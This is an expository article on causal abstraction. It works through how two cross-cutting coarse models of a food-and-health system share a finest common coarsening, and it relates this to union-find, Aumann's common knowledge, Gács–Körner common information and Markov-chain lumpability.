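# Common coarsenings of two cross-cutting causal models and what they discard

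## What it means for two causal models to share a coarser one

A causal model is a mathematical description of a system that lets us predict the effects of actions, such as giving a patient a drug or heating a gas. One system usually has many such descriptions. A physicist can describe a litre of gas by tracking every molecule or by giving only its temperature and pressure, and both descriptions may be correct. Researchers who study *causal abstraction* ask when a coarse model is a faithful simplification of a detailed one, so that someone using only the coarse model makes no mistakes about the effects of actions.

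Most of that research compares one detailed model with one coarse model. In a less familiar case, two people simplify the same system in different ways, and each discards something the other keeps. Their models *cross-cut*, meaning that neither is a simplification of the other. Both people may still reach the same third model by discarding a little more. The questions are then what this shared model contains, whether it still correctly predicts the effects of actions, and which distinctions that matter to someone are lost.

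The answers depend on exact definitions. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) find no unified formalism and no consensus on which of several closely related notions suits which situation, but they find that one consistency requirement underlies all of them.

### Models and interventions

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, define a *structural causal model* by four parts: the variables of interest, a set of background factors whose values come from outside the model, one function for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Each function, or *mechanism*, computes its variable's value from that variable's direct causes and from background factors. Once the background factors have values, running the mechanisms in causal order gives every variable a value. A *state*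 of the model is a complete assignment of values to the variables.

An *intervention*, written do(X=x), replaces the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. A room has two light bulbs and a window, each of which independently gives light with probability 1/2, and the room is bright if at least one of them does. With no intervention, the room is bright with probability 7/8. Removing one bulb lowers this to 3/4, and removing both lowers it to 1/2. The person in the room has no access to the switch, so the model allows removing either bulb, removing both, or doing nothing, but not turning a bulb on. The list of allowed interventions matters because a simplified model can be faithful for a short list and fail for a longer one.

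The main example has two variables. F is the food a person eats, one of f1 to f6. Y is the person's health afterwards: y1 (well), y2 (mildly ill), y3 (severely ill) or y4 (dead). A single background factor determines which food the person eats if nobody intervenes. The mechanism for Y maps f1, f2 and f3 to y1, f4 to y4, f5 to y3, and f6 to y2. Serving somebody f4 is do(F=f4), and the mechanism for Y then yields y4. A doctor who makes a patient well regardless of what they ate performs do(Y=y1), which overrides the mechanism for Y and leaves F unchanged. Of the 6 × 4 = 24 combinations of F and Y, only six, one for each food, can occur unless somebody sets Y directly.

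### Two routes to the same place

Suppose the staff of an emergency ward want a simpler model. They need to know whether a person is well, can stay at home, or is an emergency, so they treat y3 and y4 as one outcome. They also group the foods as {f1,f2}, {f3}, {f4,f5} and {f6}. The result is Model 1. The function that maps each detailed state to its coarse one, for instance (f5, y3) to ({f4,f5}, {y3,y4}), is called an *abstraction map* and is usually written τ.

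Any function could regroup states. What makes τ an abstraction map is that it respects interventions, and Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the condition as two routes from a detailed act to a coarse outcome. On one route, perform the act in the detailed model, see what state results, and translate that state with τ. On the other, translate the act first and perform its translation in the coarse model. The routes must end in the same place. In symbols, let L(u, i) be the state of the detailed model when the background factors have value u and somebody performs intervention i, and let H be the same thing for the coarse model. Then

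τ(L(u, i)) = H(σ(u), ω(i)) for every u and every allowed i,

where ω translates interventions and σ translates background factors.

If a person who would have chosen f1 is served f4 instead, the detailed model gives (f4, y4), which τ turns into ({f4,f5}, {y3,y4}). On the other route, "serve f4" becomes "serve something from {f4,f5}", and the mechanism of Model 1 sends that class to {y3,y4}, so the routes agree. They also agree for f5, which causes severe illness rather than death, because Model 1 merges those two outcomes. They would not agree if the ward had put f3 and f4 in one class. Because f3 leaves people well, f4 kills them, and Model 1 keeps those outcomes apart, no single entry for the class {f3,f4} could be right about both foods.

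Medical researchers have made this kind of mistake. Rubenstein and colleagues recount that researchers long considered total blood cholesterol a cause of heart disease, but their diet trials conflicted because raising the total seemed harmful in some and protective in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on the heart according to the consensus the paper reports. Two diets could raise the total equally, one through LDL and the other through HDL, so "raise total cholesterol" did not specify a definite intervention.

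The published definitions differ in how strictly they impose the two-route condition. Rubenstein and colleagues require that, for each allowed intervention, applying τ to the detailed model's distribution over states gives the coarse model's distribution under the translated intervention. They call a coarse model that meets this requirement an *exact transformation*. Beckers and Halpern require the condition to hold for every distribution over background factors, and they prove that this is equivalent to the existence of a map σ that satisfies the equation above case by case. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives a categorical definition, in which applying the mechanisms before or after the map to the coarse level must again give the same result.

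Rubenstein and colleagues also let the modeller choose ω, within limits, while Beckers and Halpern derive it from τ. To translate do(F=f4), they would apply τ to the four detailed states in which F is f4, one for each outcome. This gives every coarse state in which the food class is {f4,f5}, so the translation is "set the food class to {f4,f5}". Some detailed interventions have no coarse translation. In their voting example, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, the coarse model records only the number of yes votes in each group and the winner, and a campaign can run two advertisements. Running an advertisement has a coarse translation, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes does not, because the first group's count could still be anywhere from 1 to 33 and no coarse variable is fixed.

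They also require τ to be *surjective*, meaning that every coarse state is the image of some detailed state. The reason, according to Zennaro's (2022) review of the competing definitions, *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, is that everything that can happen in the coarse model should have an explanation in the detailed one. Without this requirement, a coarse model could contain an extra variable with no counterpart in the detailed model, and could behave in any way when that variable took a value that no detailed state maps to.

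### Merging values and clustering variables

The emergency ward example kept both variables and only merged some of their values. Merging dosages is a common case. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, describe a trial model in which 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg of aspirin all become "took aspirin". This is legitimate as long as, for each individual, all four doses would lead to the same outcome.

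One can also group several variables into a *cluster* and treat the cluster as a single variable. Zennaro's review divides an abstraction into a structural layer, which maps variables to variables, and a distributional layer, which maps values to values. In practice the two operations often occur together. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, use a study of restaurant meals and body mass index in which the detailed data include the restaurant, the dish, and its grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein. A food scientist who thinks that only energy matters clusters the three nutrients into one variable. This loses no information, because a value of the new variable is still a triple of amounts. The scientist loses information by computing calories as 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein and keeping only the total. A dish with 50 g of carbohydrate, 10 g of fat and 20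 g of protein has 370 calories, and so does one with 41 g, 14 g and 20 g, so the coarse model gives both dishes the same value.

The scientist also drops the restaurant from the model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks such simplifications into three steps: removing some variables, clustering the rest, and then merging values. Beckers and Halpern use the term *constructive abstraction* only when each coarse variable depends solely on its own cluster.

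The distinction matters because two cross-cutting models can differ in either way. They may use the same variables but merge different values, or they may divide the system into different variables. The foods example is of the first, simpler kind.

### Partitions, and two ways to sort six foods

Merging values creates a *partition*, a division of a set into classes with each element in exactly one class. An abstraction map partitions the detailed states by putting two states in the same class when it sends them to the same coarse state. This partition and the names of the coarse states fully specify the map.

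One partition *refines* another if each of its classes lies inside a class of the other. It then separates any elements that the other separates, and perhaps more. For example, the partition {f1}, {f2}, {f3,f4,f5,f6} refines {f1,f2}, {f3,f4,f5,f6}. Many pairs of partitions *cross-cut*, meaning that neither refines the other.

Now let a registry of deaths build a model of its own. The registry cares whether a person is well, ill or dead, and it merges the two grades of illness. Its food classes are {f1}, {f2,f3}, {f4} and {f5,f6}. Call this Model 2. Side by side, the two models look like this:

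| Food | Outcome | Food class, Model 1 | Outcome class, Model 1 | Food class, Model 2 | Outcome class, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | y1 | {f1,f2} | {y1} | {f1} | {y1} |
| f2 | y1 | {f1,f2} | {y1} | {f2,f3} | {y1} |
| f3 | y1 | {f3} | {y1} | {f2,f3} | {y1} |
| f4 | y4 | {f4,f5} | {y3,y4} | {f4} | {y4} |
| f5 | y3 | {f4,f5} | {y3,y4} | {f5,f6} | {y2,y3} |
| f6 | y2 | {f6} | {y2} | {f5,f6} | {y2,y3} |

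Model 2 also passes the two-route test. It merges foods f2 and f3, which both leave people well, and foods f5 and f6, which lead to y3 and y2, outcomes it also merges. Each model on its own is therefore a faithful simplification of the same system.

The two models cross-cut on foods. Model 1 merges f1 with f2, which Model 2 keeps apart, and Model 2 merges f2 with f3, which Model 1 keeps apart. The same happens with f4, f5 and f6. On outcomes, Model 1 merges severe illness with death, and Model 2 merges severe illness with mild illness. Each model has twelve states, from four food classes and three outcome classes, so counting states doesn't show which is coarser.

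Two partitions of one set always have a *finest common coarsening*, which is a partition that both refine and that refines every other partition they both refine. They also have a coarsest common refinement, which keeps every distinction found in at least one of them. In the table, no two foods have the same pair of classes, so a person who knew a meal's class in both models could name the food. The common refinement therefore separates all the foods, although the ward and the registry each lose some distinctions between them. The finest common coarsening keeps only distinctions found in both models.

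The standard names for these two partitions, *join* and *meet*, are easy to confuse because they depend on which partitions count as higher. In the mathematics of ordered sets, the join of two things is the lowest thing that lies above both, and the meet is the highest thing that lies below both. If coarser partitions count as higher, the finest common coarsening is the join. If more informative partitions count as higher, as in economics, where a partition often represents what somebody knows, the finest common coarsening is the meet. The same word can therefore refer to different partitions in different texts. From here on, coarser partitions count as higher, so the finest common coarsening of two partitions is their join.

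### Why the two models need a correspondence

So far we have used the detailed model to determine which classes of Model 1 overlap which classes of Model 2. Without it, or another source of that information, the question of what two models share has silly answers.

A model of the weather might have one variable, with the values dry and wet, and a model of a loaf of bread might have one variable, with the values fresh and stale. One function maps dry to 0 and wet to 1, and another maps fresh to 0 and stale to 1. Both are surjective, and both respect interventions, since "make it wet" and "let the loaf go stale" each become "set the variable to 1". Strictly by the definitions, the two models share a two-valued model and lose nothing when mapped to it. Mapping stale to 0 and fresh to 1 would work equally well, and nothing in either model favours one choice over the other.

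Beckers and Halpern noticed a related problem. If the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, and each model puts all its probability on one background setting, then any two models are exact transformations of each other, however unrelated their subjects. They treat this as a defect of the definition and fix it by requiring the condition to hold for every probability distribution. This rules out their example but not the weather and bread models, which have the same form and so can't be separated by any condition on form alone.

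The missing information is which states can occur together. A *correspondence* records this as a list of pairs (a, b), where a is a state of one model, b is a state of the other, and the system can be in both at once. If α and β are the maps from the two models into a proposed shared model, they must satisfy α(a) = β(b) for every pair on the list. Any weather can occur with any loaf, so the list contains all four pairs. The pairs (dry, fresh), (wet, fresh) and (wet, stale) give α(dry) = β(fresh) = α(wet) = β(stale), so all four states map to the same shared state. As they should, the weather and bread models share only the *trivial coarsening*, the model with a single state, which any two models share.

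When a detailed model of the whole system is available, it determines which states of the two models correspond. State a of Model 1 corresponds to state b of Model 2 exactly when some detailed state maps to both. α and β agree on all such pairs exactly when every detailed state maps to the same final state through Model 1 as through Model 2. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations compose, so a faithful simplification of Model 1 is also a faithful simplification of the detailed model.

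Often nobody has the detailed model, and the ward and the registry must draw up the list by comparing cases. The list must cover the states that only an intervention can bring about, including those in which somebody has set Y directly, as when a person eats f1 and dies of something else. Suppose nobody ever chooses to eat f2 or f5. Every meal on record is then f1, f3, f4 or f6, and the table shows what the two offices would find. The ward's {f1,f2} always appears with the registry's {f1}, {f3} with {f2,f3}, {f4,f5} with {f4}, and {f6} with {f5,f6}. The outcomes also match one to one. The two offices would conclude that they had the same model under different names, and that their shared model kept all twelve states. If somebody then serves f5, the ward files the meal under {f4,f5} and the registry files it under {f5,f6}. But the translation based on the records matches {f4,f5} with {f4},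 so it predicts a death where there is a severe illness.

Matching states is still not enough, because two different acts can produce the same state. Suppose the ward wrongly believes that {f4,f5} leaves people well, and the correspondence pairs the registry's act "serve f4" with the ward's act "serve {f4,f5} and make the person severely ill or dead". The resulting states match, and the ward's error stays hidden because its act overrides the mechanism the ward has wrong. Beckers and Halpern give a simpler example. In one model X1 causes X2 and in the other the two are independent, yet each model is a transformation of the other if setting X1 alone in the first model may count as setting both variables in the second. They conclude that the map on states should determine the map on acts.

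Rubenstein and colleagues raise a similar concern. In one of their examples, two causes always sum to zero when nobody intervenes. A poorly chosen translation can then match "do nothing" in the detailed model with "set the sum to zero" in the coarse one, and every distribution will still agree. In another example, it is natural in the detailed model to force one cause to zero and then force the second as well, but these acts translate to "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", which contradict each other. They rule out both cases by requiring the translation ω to preserve order, meaning that if one act includes everything another does, its translation must include everything the other's translation does.

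A workable rule for two coarse models of one system is that an act in one corresponds to an act in the other when a single physical act carries out both. Serving f5 carries out the ward's "serve {f4,f5}" and the registry's "serve {f5,f6}". Serving f4 also carries out the ward's "serve {f4,f5}", but it carries out a different registry act, "serve {f4}". So an act, like a state, can have several partners in the other model. The ward's "serve {f6}" and the registry's "serve {f4}" do not correspond, because no meal carries out both.

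A *common coarsening* of two causal models is a third model with an abstraction map from each, such that the two maps agree on all corresponding states and acts. It is the finest one if every other common coarsening is a further coarsening of it. A finest one always exists for bare partitions, but it may not exist for causal models, because the join of the partitions must also pass the two-route test. Where a finest one exists, it may also be a *pushout*, the term in category theory for a common coarsening through which every other one factors in exactly one way. The trivial model is always a common coarsening, but we can expect a more informative one for the ward and registry models, since both have an outcome class that contains only y1.

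## Finding the distinctions that both models can express

The ward and the registry can work out which states they share from the correspondence alone. They write down every class of both models and draw a line between two classes whenever at least one possible state belongs to both. The result is the *overlap graph*. Its lines only join classes of different models, because two classes of the same model never share a state. They then pick any class and collect it along with every class they can reach by following the lines. Such a collection is a *connected component*, and each component becomes one class of the shared partition.

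The foods give eight classes and six lines, one line for each food. The graph consists of two separate chains:

{f1} – {f1,f2} – {f2,f3} – {f3}

{f4} – {f4,f5} – {f5,f6} – {f6}

Along each chain the registry's classes alternate with the ward's, starting with one of the registry's. The three lines of the upper chain are f1, f2 and f3, and those of the lower chain are f4, f5 and f6, so the shared food classes are {f1,f2,f3} and {f4,f5,f6}. Among the outcomes, {y1} in one model meets only {y1} in the other. The remaining classes form a chain:

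{y4} – {y3,y4} – {y2,y3} – {y2}

The shared outcome classes are therefore {y1} and {y2,y3,y4}. A forum post, *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, describes a version of the procedure that can be done by hand, in which you pool the classes of both partitions and keep merging those that overlap.

Strictly, a state is a food together with an outcome, so the full graph has twelve nodes from each model and 24 lines, one for each combination of F and Y. We can still treat the two variables separately, because every food can occur with every outcome once somebody can set Y directly. For example, a path from (f1, y2) to (f3, y4) can follow the food chain while the outcome stays at y2, then the outcome chain while the food stays at f3. The full graph therefore has 2 × 2 = 4 components. If the offices drew lines only for the six combinations that occur when nobody sets Y, eight states of each model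 would have no line, and nothing would determine how to match them.

### Union-find

Tracing chains by eye is impractical with thousands of classes, so a program usually finds the components with the *union-find* algorithm, which keeps the classes in groups. Each class stores a pointer to another member of its group, except for one representative, which points to itself. At the start, every class is in its own group. For each line on the list, the program follows the pointers from both classes to their representatives. If the representatives differ, it points one at the other, which merges the two groups. After the last line, the groups are the components.

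Every fusion lowers the number of groups by one. The foods start with eight groups, and all six lines cause a fusion, which leaves two. The full graph starts with 24 groups, and 20 of its 24 lines cause a fusion, which leaves four. The other four lines join classes that are already in the same group.

The method is fast because the program always attaches the smaller group under the larger one and, after each search, points every class it passed directly at the representative. For n classes and m lines, the work then grows as (n + m) × α(n), where α is a very slowly growing function that stays below 5 for any number of classes a computer could store. The slowest step is listing the lines, since a detailed model with twenty yes-or-no variables has over a million states, and each may contribute a line. When all combinations of values can occur and both models merge values one variable at a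 time, the same twenty variables need only twenty very small graphs.

The order of the lines makes no difference. A new line can fuse two groups but can never split one. When nobody had ever chosen f2 or f5, the records gave four lines and four food components. Serving f2 once reduces the components to three, and then serving f5 reduces them to two. Offices that know only part of the correspondence therefore tend to overestimate how many distinctions they share. If a line turns out to be a clerical error, the program must start again from the corrected list, because the pointers do not record which line caused which fusion.

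### Why the components are the right answer

Consider any quantity that has one value in each possible case, such as "the person is well" or "the food was f4". Suppose a clerk in the ward can compute it from the ward's classes by some rule g, and a clerk in the registry can compute it from the registry's classes by some rule h. Take a line of the overlap graph between ward class a and registry class b. Some possible case lies in both classes, and in that case the quantity equals g(a) and also equals h(b), so

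g(a) = h(b).

The next line in the path gives another equation of the same kind. The quantity therefore has the same value along any path, so it is constant on each component.

Now suppose that a quantity is constant on each component. Each clerk can list which component each of their own classes belongs to, then look up the value for that component. So both clerks can each compute a quantity alone if and only if it is constant on every component.

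The component label is therefore the most detailed quantity both clerks can compute, since every other such quantity is a function of it. It is also unique, apart from the names of the labels, as *A Classical Analog to Entanglement Reversibility* (2015) proves for pairs of random variables.

The proof covers any two labelling schemes. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) describes a road junction where two manufacturers' camera systems label the same passing objects, each from its own list. A third system receives only the labels and has to reconcile them. The first camera system uses "car" where the second uses "sedan" or "SUV". The finest labels on which the third system can always get agreement are "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person". Anyone who needs to separate sedans from SUVs needs the second system's original labels.

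### Death and mild illness

Both models distinguish death from mild illness. In Model 1, the ward files death under {y3,y4} and mild illness under {y2}. In Model 2, the registry files death under {y4} and mild illness under {y2,y3}. Yet the shared model puts death and mild illness in one class. Every distinction in the shared model is present in both models, but a distinction present in both models can be missing from the shared model.

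The ward groups severe illness with death, so any quantity it can compute must have the same value for both. The registry groups severe illness with mild illness, so its quantities must have the same value for those two. A quantity that both can compute therefore can't distinguish death from mild illness.

Both offices separate death from mild illness, but they draw the boundary in different places. When the elements stand in a row and every class is an unbroken run of them, as in this example, the shared partition keeps exactly the boundaries that both models draw. The ward has boundaries between y1 and y2 and between y2 and y3. The registry has boundaries between y1 and y2 and between y3 and y4, so only the one between y1 and y2 is shared. Among the foods, the ward's boundaries fall after f2, f3 and f5 and the registry's after f1, f3 and f4, so only the boundary after f3 is shared. As with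 death and mild illness, each model separates f4 from f6, but the shared model does not.

Splitting y3 from y4 in the ward's model, or y2 from y3 in the registry's, would break the chain and restore the distinction between death and mild illness. As things stand, the common coarsening records only whether a person is well.

### When nothing survives

The same mechanism can merge all the outcomes into one class. Suppose the registry simplifies its outcomes further and records only whether the person is alive, {y1,y2,y3}, or dead, {y4}. The ward keeps {y1}, {y2} and its emergency class, {y3,y4}. The registry's "alive" class overlaps all three of the ward's classes, and the emergency class also overlaps "dead", so the graph is connected. Both offices still separate a healthy person from a dead one, but they share no way of dividing the outcomes into separate classes.

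Long chains have this effect even when both descriptions are precise. Suppose two thermometers show whole degrees, but one rounds down and the other rounds to the nearest degree. A reading of 0 on the first covers temperatures from 0 up to 1, so it overlaps the readings 0 and 1 on the second. The reading 1 on the second overlaps 0 and 1 on the first. The overlaps continue upwards in this way, so a chain of 200 lines connects 0 with 100 on the first thermometer. Both thermometers distinguish freezing water from boiling water, but no rule for calling water "hot" can give the same answer on both at every temperature. With the rule "50 or more", for example, water at 49.7 degrees is hot on the second thermometer, which shows 50, but not on the first, which shows 49.

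In other cases the graph is one piece because every pairing is possible, as with the weather and the loaf of bread. This can happen even when the two descriptions are related. In an example from Karakasis and Saad, A, B and C are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1. One person sees A multiplied by B, and another sees A multiplied by C. Both numbers are 0 whenever A is 0, so they are correlated. But all four pairs of values can occur, so there is no distinction that both people could make for certain, each from their own number.

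Karakasis and Saad also report a numerical test by Hans Witsenhausen, which computes the highest possible correlation between a function of one description and a function of the other. If at least one description has finitely many values, the two share a nontrivial distinction exactly when this maximum is 1. The functions that reach 1 may not capture every shared distinction. In the camera example, separating "vehicle" from "person" gives a perfect correlation, but the shared labels also separate light from heavy vehicles.

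### Aumann's common knowledge

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, arrived at the same partition by asking what two people know. Each person has a partition of the possible states and learns only which of their own classes contains the true one. A person knows an event if that class lies entirely inside it. The event is *common knowledge* if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. This happens exactly when the true state's class in the finest common coarsening lies entirely inside the event. Aumann calls this coarsening the meet, while Madaleno, Pereira and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles*, call it the join.

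Suppose Ann sees the ward's outcome classes, Bob sees the registry's, and the person has died. Ann's class is {y3,y4} and Bob's is {y4}, so both know that the illness was not mild. But Ann can't rule out y3, and in that case Bob's class would be {y2,y3} and he would not know that the illness was not mild. Ann therefore does not know that Bob knows this, so it is not common knowledge. It is common knowledge, however, that the person is not well, because no chain of outcomes, each of which Ann or Bob can't tell from the one before, leads from y4 to y1.

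Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2007), in *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, prove the general claim step by step along such a chain. If the chain leads from the true state to a state outside the event, then whoever is uncertain at the last step does not know the event there. The person uncertain one step earlier can't rule out that the other doesn't know, and the same reasoning applies at each step back to the true state. The chain from death to mild illness has two steps, so Ann does not know that Bob knows the event. A longer chain would allow more layers of "she knows that he knows" before one failed.

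In a puzzle from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), three people's partitions share no distinctions at all. The three eat barbecued ribs, and each can see whether the others have sauce on their faces but can't see their own. There are eight states, and each diner's partition pairs the states that differ only in that diner's own face. Changing one face at a time connects any two states in at most three steps, so nothing about the faces is common knowledge. Even if all three are messy and each sees two messy faces, it is not common knowledge that anybody is messy. When the cook announces that at least one person is, the state with three clean faces is ruled out. The other seven remain connected, so the announcement is all that is common knowledge about the faces. To find what three partitions share, one finds what the first two share and then what that has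 in common with the third.

Aumann's famous theorem assumes that both people accept the same probability distribution before they learn anything. If their probabilities for an event then become common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. The partition makes the proof short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is p and Bob's is q. The component consists of whole classes of Ann's, and she assigns the event probability p in each of them. The event's probability given the component is an average of these values, so it is also p. The same reasoning with Bob's classes gives q, so p = q.

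Suppose people choose the six foods, f1 to f6, with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.195, 0.01 and 0.195. Ann and Bob now look at food classes, and the meal is f4. Ann sees {f4,f5} and gives f4 a probability of 0.195/0.205, about 95%. Bob sees {f4} and gives it 100%. The theorem allows them to disagree because neither probability is common knowledge. If the meal were f6, which lies in the same component, both would give f4 a probability of 0%. Once Bob states his 100%, Ann learns that the meal was f4 and gives it 100% too.

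The finest common coarsening can depend on whether states with probability zero are counted. According to Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Common Knowledge with Probability 1*, Aumann assumed that whenever two classes share a state, their overlap has positive probability. They give an example with two people's partitions of three states, which correspond to mild illness, severe illness and death in our example. The middle state has probability zero and the other two have one half each. The middle state still connects the other two, so the finest common coarsening is trivial. But when the first state is true, both people are certain of it, certain that the other is certain, and so on. Brandenburger and Dekel resolve the mismatch by adding to each person's partition the events to which that person gives probability zero whatever they learn. They note that deleting the probability-zero states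 works for a finite list of states but does not extend to infinite ones.

This repair is sensible for beliefs about what happens when nobody interferes. But the overlap graph of two causal models must keep its line for a food that nobody ever chooses, because a cook can still serve it.

### Gács and Körner's common information

In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much two correlated observations have in common. Let X and Y be two random quantities, such as the ward's class and the registry's class of a randomly chosen meal. As Karakasis and Saad state the definition, we consider every quantity W that can be computed exactly from X alone and also from Y alone. The *common information* K is the highest *entropy* that any such W can have. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible values, where p is the probability of each, so a fair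 coin has an entropy of 1 bit.

*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) identifies the solution with the connected components of a graph in which a line joins two values if they can occur together with positive probability. K is thus the entropy of the component label. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) explains K as the rate at which randomness can be extracted simultaneously from both sources. Suppose Ann and Bob each observe a long series of meals through their own food classes and want to end up with the same string of random bits without talking to each other. K is the largest number of bits per meal they can hope for.

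In our example, the component {f1,f2,f3} has probability 0.6 and {f4,f5,f6} has probability 0.4. The entropy of the label is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or about 0.97 bits.

The more familiar measure of what two quantities share is their *mutual information*, I = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), which is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. The ward's food class has probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.205 and 0.195, and its entropy is about 1.92 bits. The registry's class has the same entropy because it has the same four probabilities in another order. The pair of classes identifies the food, so H(X,Y) is the entropy of the food, about 2.38 bits. The mutual information is 1.92 + 1.92 − 2.38, or about 1.46 bits, which is about 1.5 times the common information.

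Karakasis and Saad give the general relation. K is never larger than I, and the two are equal exactly when X and Y are independent once the component is known. In our example they are far from independent within the components:

| Component | Probability | Information the two classes give about each other inside it | Contribution to I |
|---|---|---|---|
| {f1,f2,f3} | 0.6 | 0.25 bits | 0.15 bits |
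| {f4,f5,f6} | 0.4 | 0.86 bits | 0.34 bits |

These contributions add up to the gap of 0.49 bits. Most of the gap comes from the second component, where the two offices almost agree. If the ward reports {f6}, the registry's class is always {f5,f6}. If the ward reports {f4,f5}, the registry's class is {f4} in about 95% of cases. Each office can therefore predict very well whether the other filed a meal on the f4 side or the f6 side. Mutual information counts these predictions even though they are imperfect, but common information counts only distinctions that both offices can make with certainty. They can't make this one with certainty because the ward groups f5 with f4 and the registry groups it with f6, although f5 is only one meal in a hundred.

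When the dependence is only statistical, two variables can have mutual information but no common information. Karakasis and Saad give the example of two normally distributed measurements whose correlation is high but not perfect. By their formula, a correlation of 0.999 yields about 4.5 bits of mutual information, but the common information is zero because any value of one measurement can occur with any value of the other. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) states that for K to be nonzero, X and Y must both contain an identical part Q that is itself uncertain, whatever else they contain. For the foods, Q is the component, and the rest of the ward's class specifies where in the component the meal lies.

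The component label depends on which pairs can occur, not on how often they occur, as *Common Reconstructions in the Successive Refinement Problem with Receiver Side Information* (2016) points out about the underlying graph. If f5 becomes rarer while f4 and f6 share the rest of the 0.4 equally, K stays at 0.97 bits, whether f5 is one meal in a thousand or one in a million. When the probability of f5 reaches exactly zero, the lower chain breaks, {f4} and {f6} become separate components, and K jumps to 1.37 bits, while the mutual information rises smoothly from 1.46 to 1.52 over the whole change. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) also notes that the Gács–Körner quantity is discontinuous. A modeller who ignores so rare a food accepts a shared model that is sometimes wrong, because the two offices cannot always distinguish f4 from f6 in the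 same way as long as f5 can be served.

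## Checking that merged values still predict the effects of interventions

Joining the ward's classes with the registry's leaves two kinds of food, safe {f1,f2,f3} and unsafe {f4,f5,f6}, and two kinds of outcome, well {y1} and not well {y2,y3,y4}. To turn these classes into a causal model, the offices also need a mechanism that gives an outcome class for each food class. The mechanism must hold for every food in the class, because a cook who serves "unsafe food" has to serve a particular one.

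In this example such a mechanism exists. Safe food gives "well" and unsafe food gives "not well", which covers mild illness, severe illness and death. The detailed model has 35 interventions, counting "do nothing", because one can serve any of six foods or leave the food alone, and set any of four outcomes or leave the outcome alone. These translate into nine coarse interventions. Serving f5, for example, becomes serving unsafe food. All 35 pass the two-route test.

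This follows from each of the offices' models passing the test in a strict form.

### Merged values with the same effects

A coarse model is *exactly consistent* if the detailed values within each class have the same effects, as far as the coarse model can describe those effects. Xia and Bareinboim call this requirement the *abstract invariance condition*. If τ maps two detailed states to the same coarse state, then running a mechanism on either one, with the same background factors, must give results in the same class.

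Suppose two models merge values of the same variables and both are exactly consistent. If we join their classes one variable at a time, we can prove that the joined model is also exactly consistent.

Let V be a variable with two direct causes, A and B. Take two settings of the causes, (a, b) and (a′, b′), where a and a′ are in the same joined class of A, and b and b′ are in the same joined class of B. We need to show that V is in the same joined class under both settings. Because a and a′ are in the same component of the overlap graph, they are connected by a chain of values in which each consecutive pair shares a class in Model 1 or Model 2.

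Starting at (a, b), we change A one link at a time along this chain, keeping B at b and the background factors fixed. If two neighbouring values of A share a class in Model 1, the exact consistency of Model 1 means that the two resulting values of V also share a class in Model 1. The same holds for Model 2. Each joined class is a union of Model 1 classes and also a union of Model 2 classes, so V stays in the same joined class at every step until A reaches a′. We then change B from b to b′ along its own chain in the same way. Any further causes can also be changed this way, one at a time.

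The unsafe foods give a short example of the walk. The ward merges f4 with f5, and switching from f4 to f5 changes the outcome from y4 to y3, which the ward also merges. The registry merges f5 with f6, and switching from f5 to f6 changes the outcome from y3 to y2, which the registry also merges. Together, the two steps change the outcome from death to mild illness, and all three outcomes are "not well".

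The joined class of each variable depends only on the joined classes of its causes and on the background factors, so each variable has a well-defined coarse mechanism. Running the mechanisms in causal order then puts every variable in the class that the coarse model predicts, even when some variables are set by intervention. For the same reason, the mapping from each original model to the joined model passes the two-route test, so the joined model is a common coarsening of both.

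Causes and effects have to be coarsened together. If the ward adopted the shared food classes but still separated {y2} from {y3,y4}, it could not assign a single outcome to unsafe food, because that class contains both f6, which leads to {y2}, and f4, which leads to {y3,y4}.

The proof also assumes that interventions can produce every combination of causes on the path between two merged combinations. For example, a rod might hold a lamp's two switches together, so that either both are up and the lamp is on, or both are down and it is off. One model leaves out the left switch and another leaves out the right one, and both predict the lamp correctly. Merging the models one variable at a time leaves out both switches, so the result can't predict whether the lamp is on. The merge fails because the path from "both up" to "both down" passes through "one up, one down", which the rod prevents.

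If somebody removes the rod, at least one electrician turns out to be wrong, and the proof applies again. With the rod in place, the remedy is to join whole states, because both electricians distinguish the two positions that can occur. Beckers and Halpern describe a less contrived case. In a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, a coarse model records how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can differ by at most 2,500, and setting one usually limits the values the other can take.

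### Mechanisms with chance in them

The proof held the background factors fixed, so it compared what would happen to the same person after two different meals. Researchers usually know only probabilities, such as the share of patients whom a drug cures. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients, but not the same half. Merging them into "treatment" gives wrong predictions for many individual patients but the right cure rate. If the background factors of different variables are independent, probabilities are enough to predict what an intervention does to a population, so we need only require that the values we merge give the same probability to each *class* of effects.

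Mathematicians know this condition from *Markov chains*, processes that jump from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates Kemeny and Snell's theorem that merging states into groups yields a new Markov chain exactly when, for any two groups, every state in the first has the same total probability of jumping into the second. This condition is usually called *strong lumpability*, although Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026) prefer "ordinary lumpability" in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities*.

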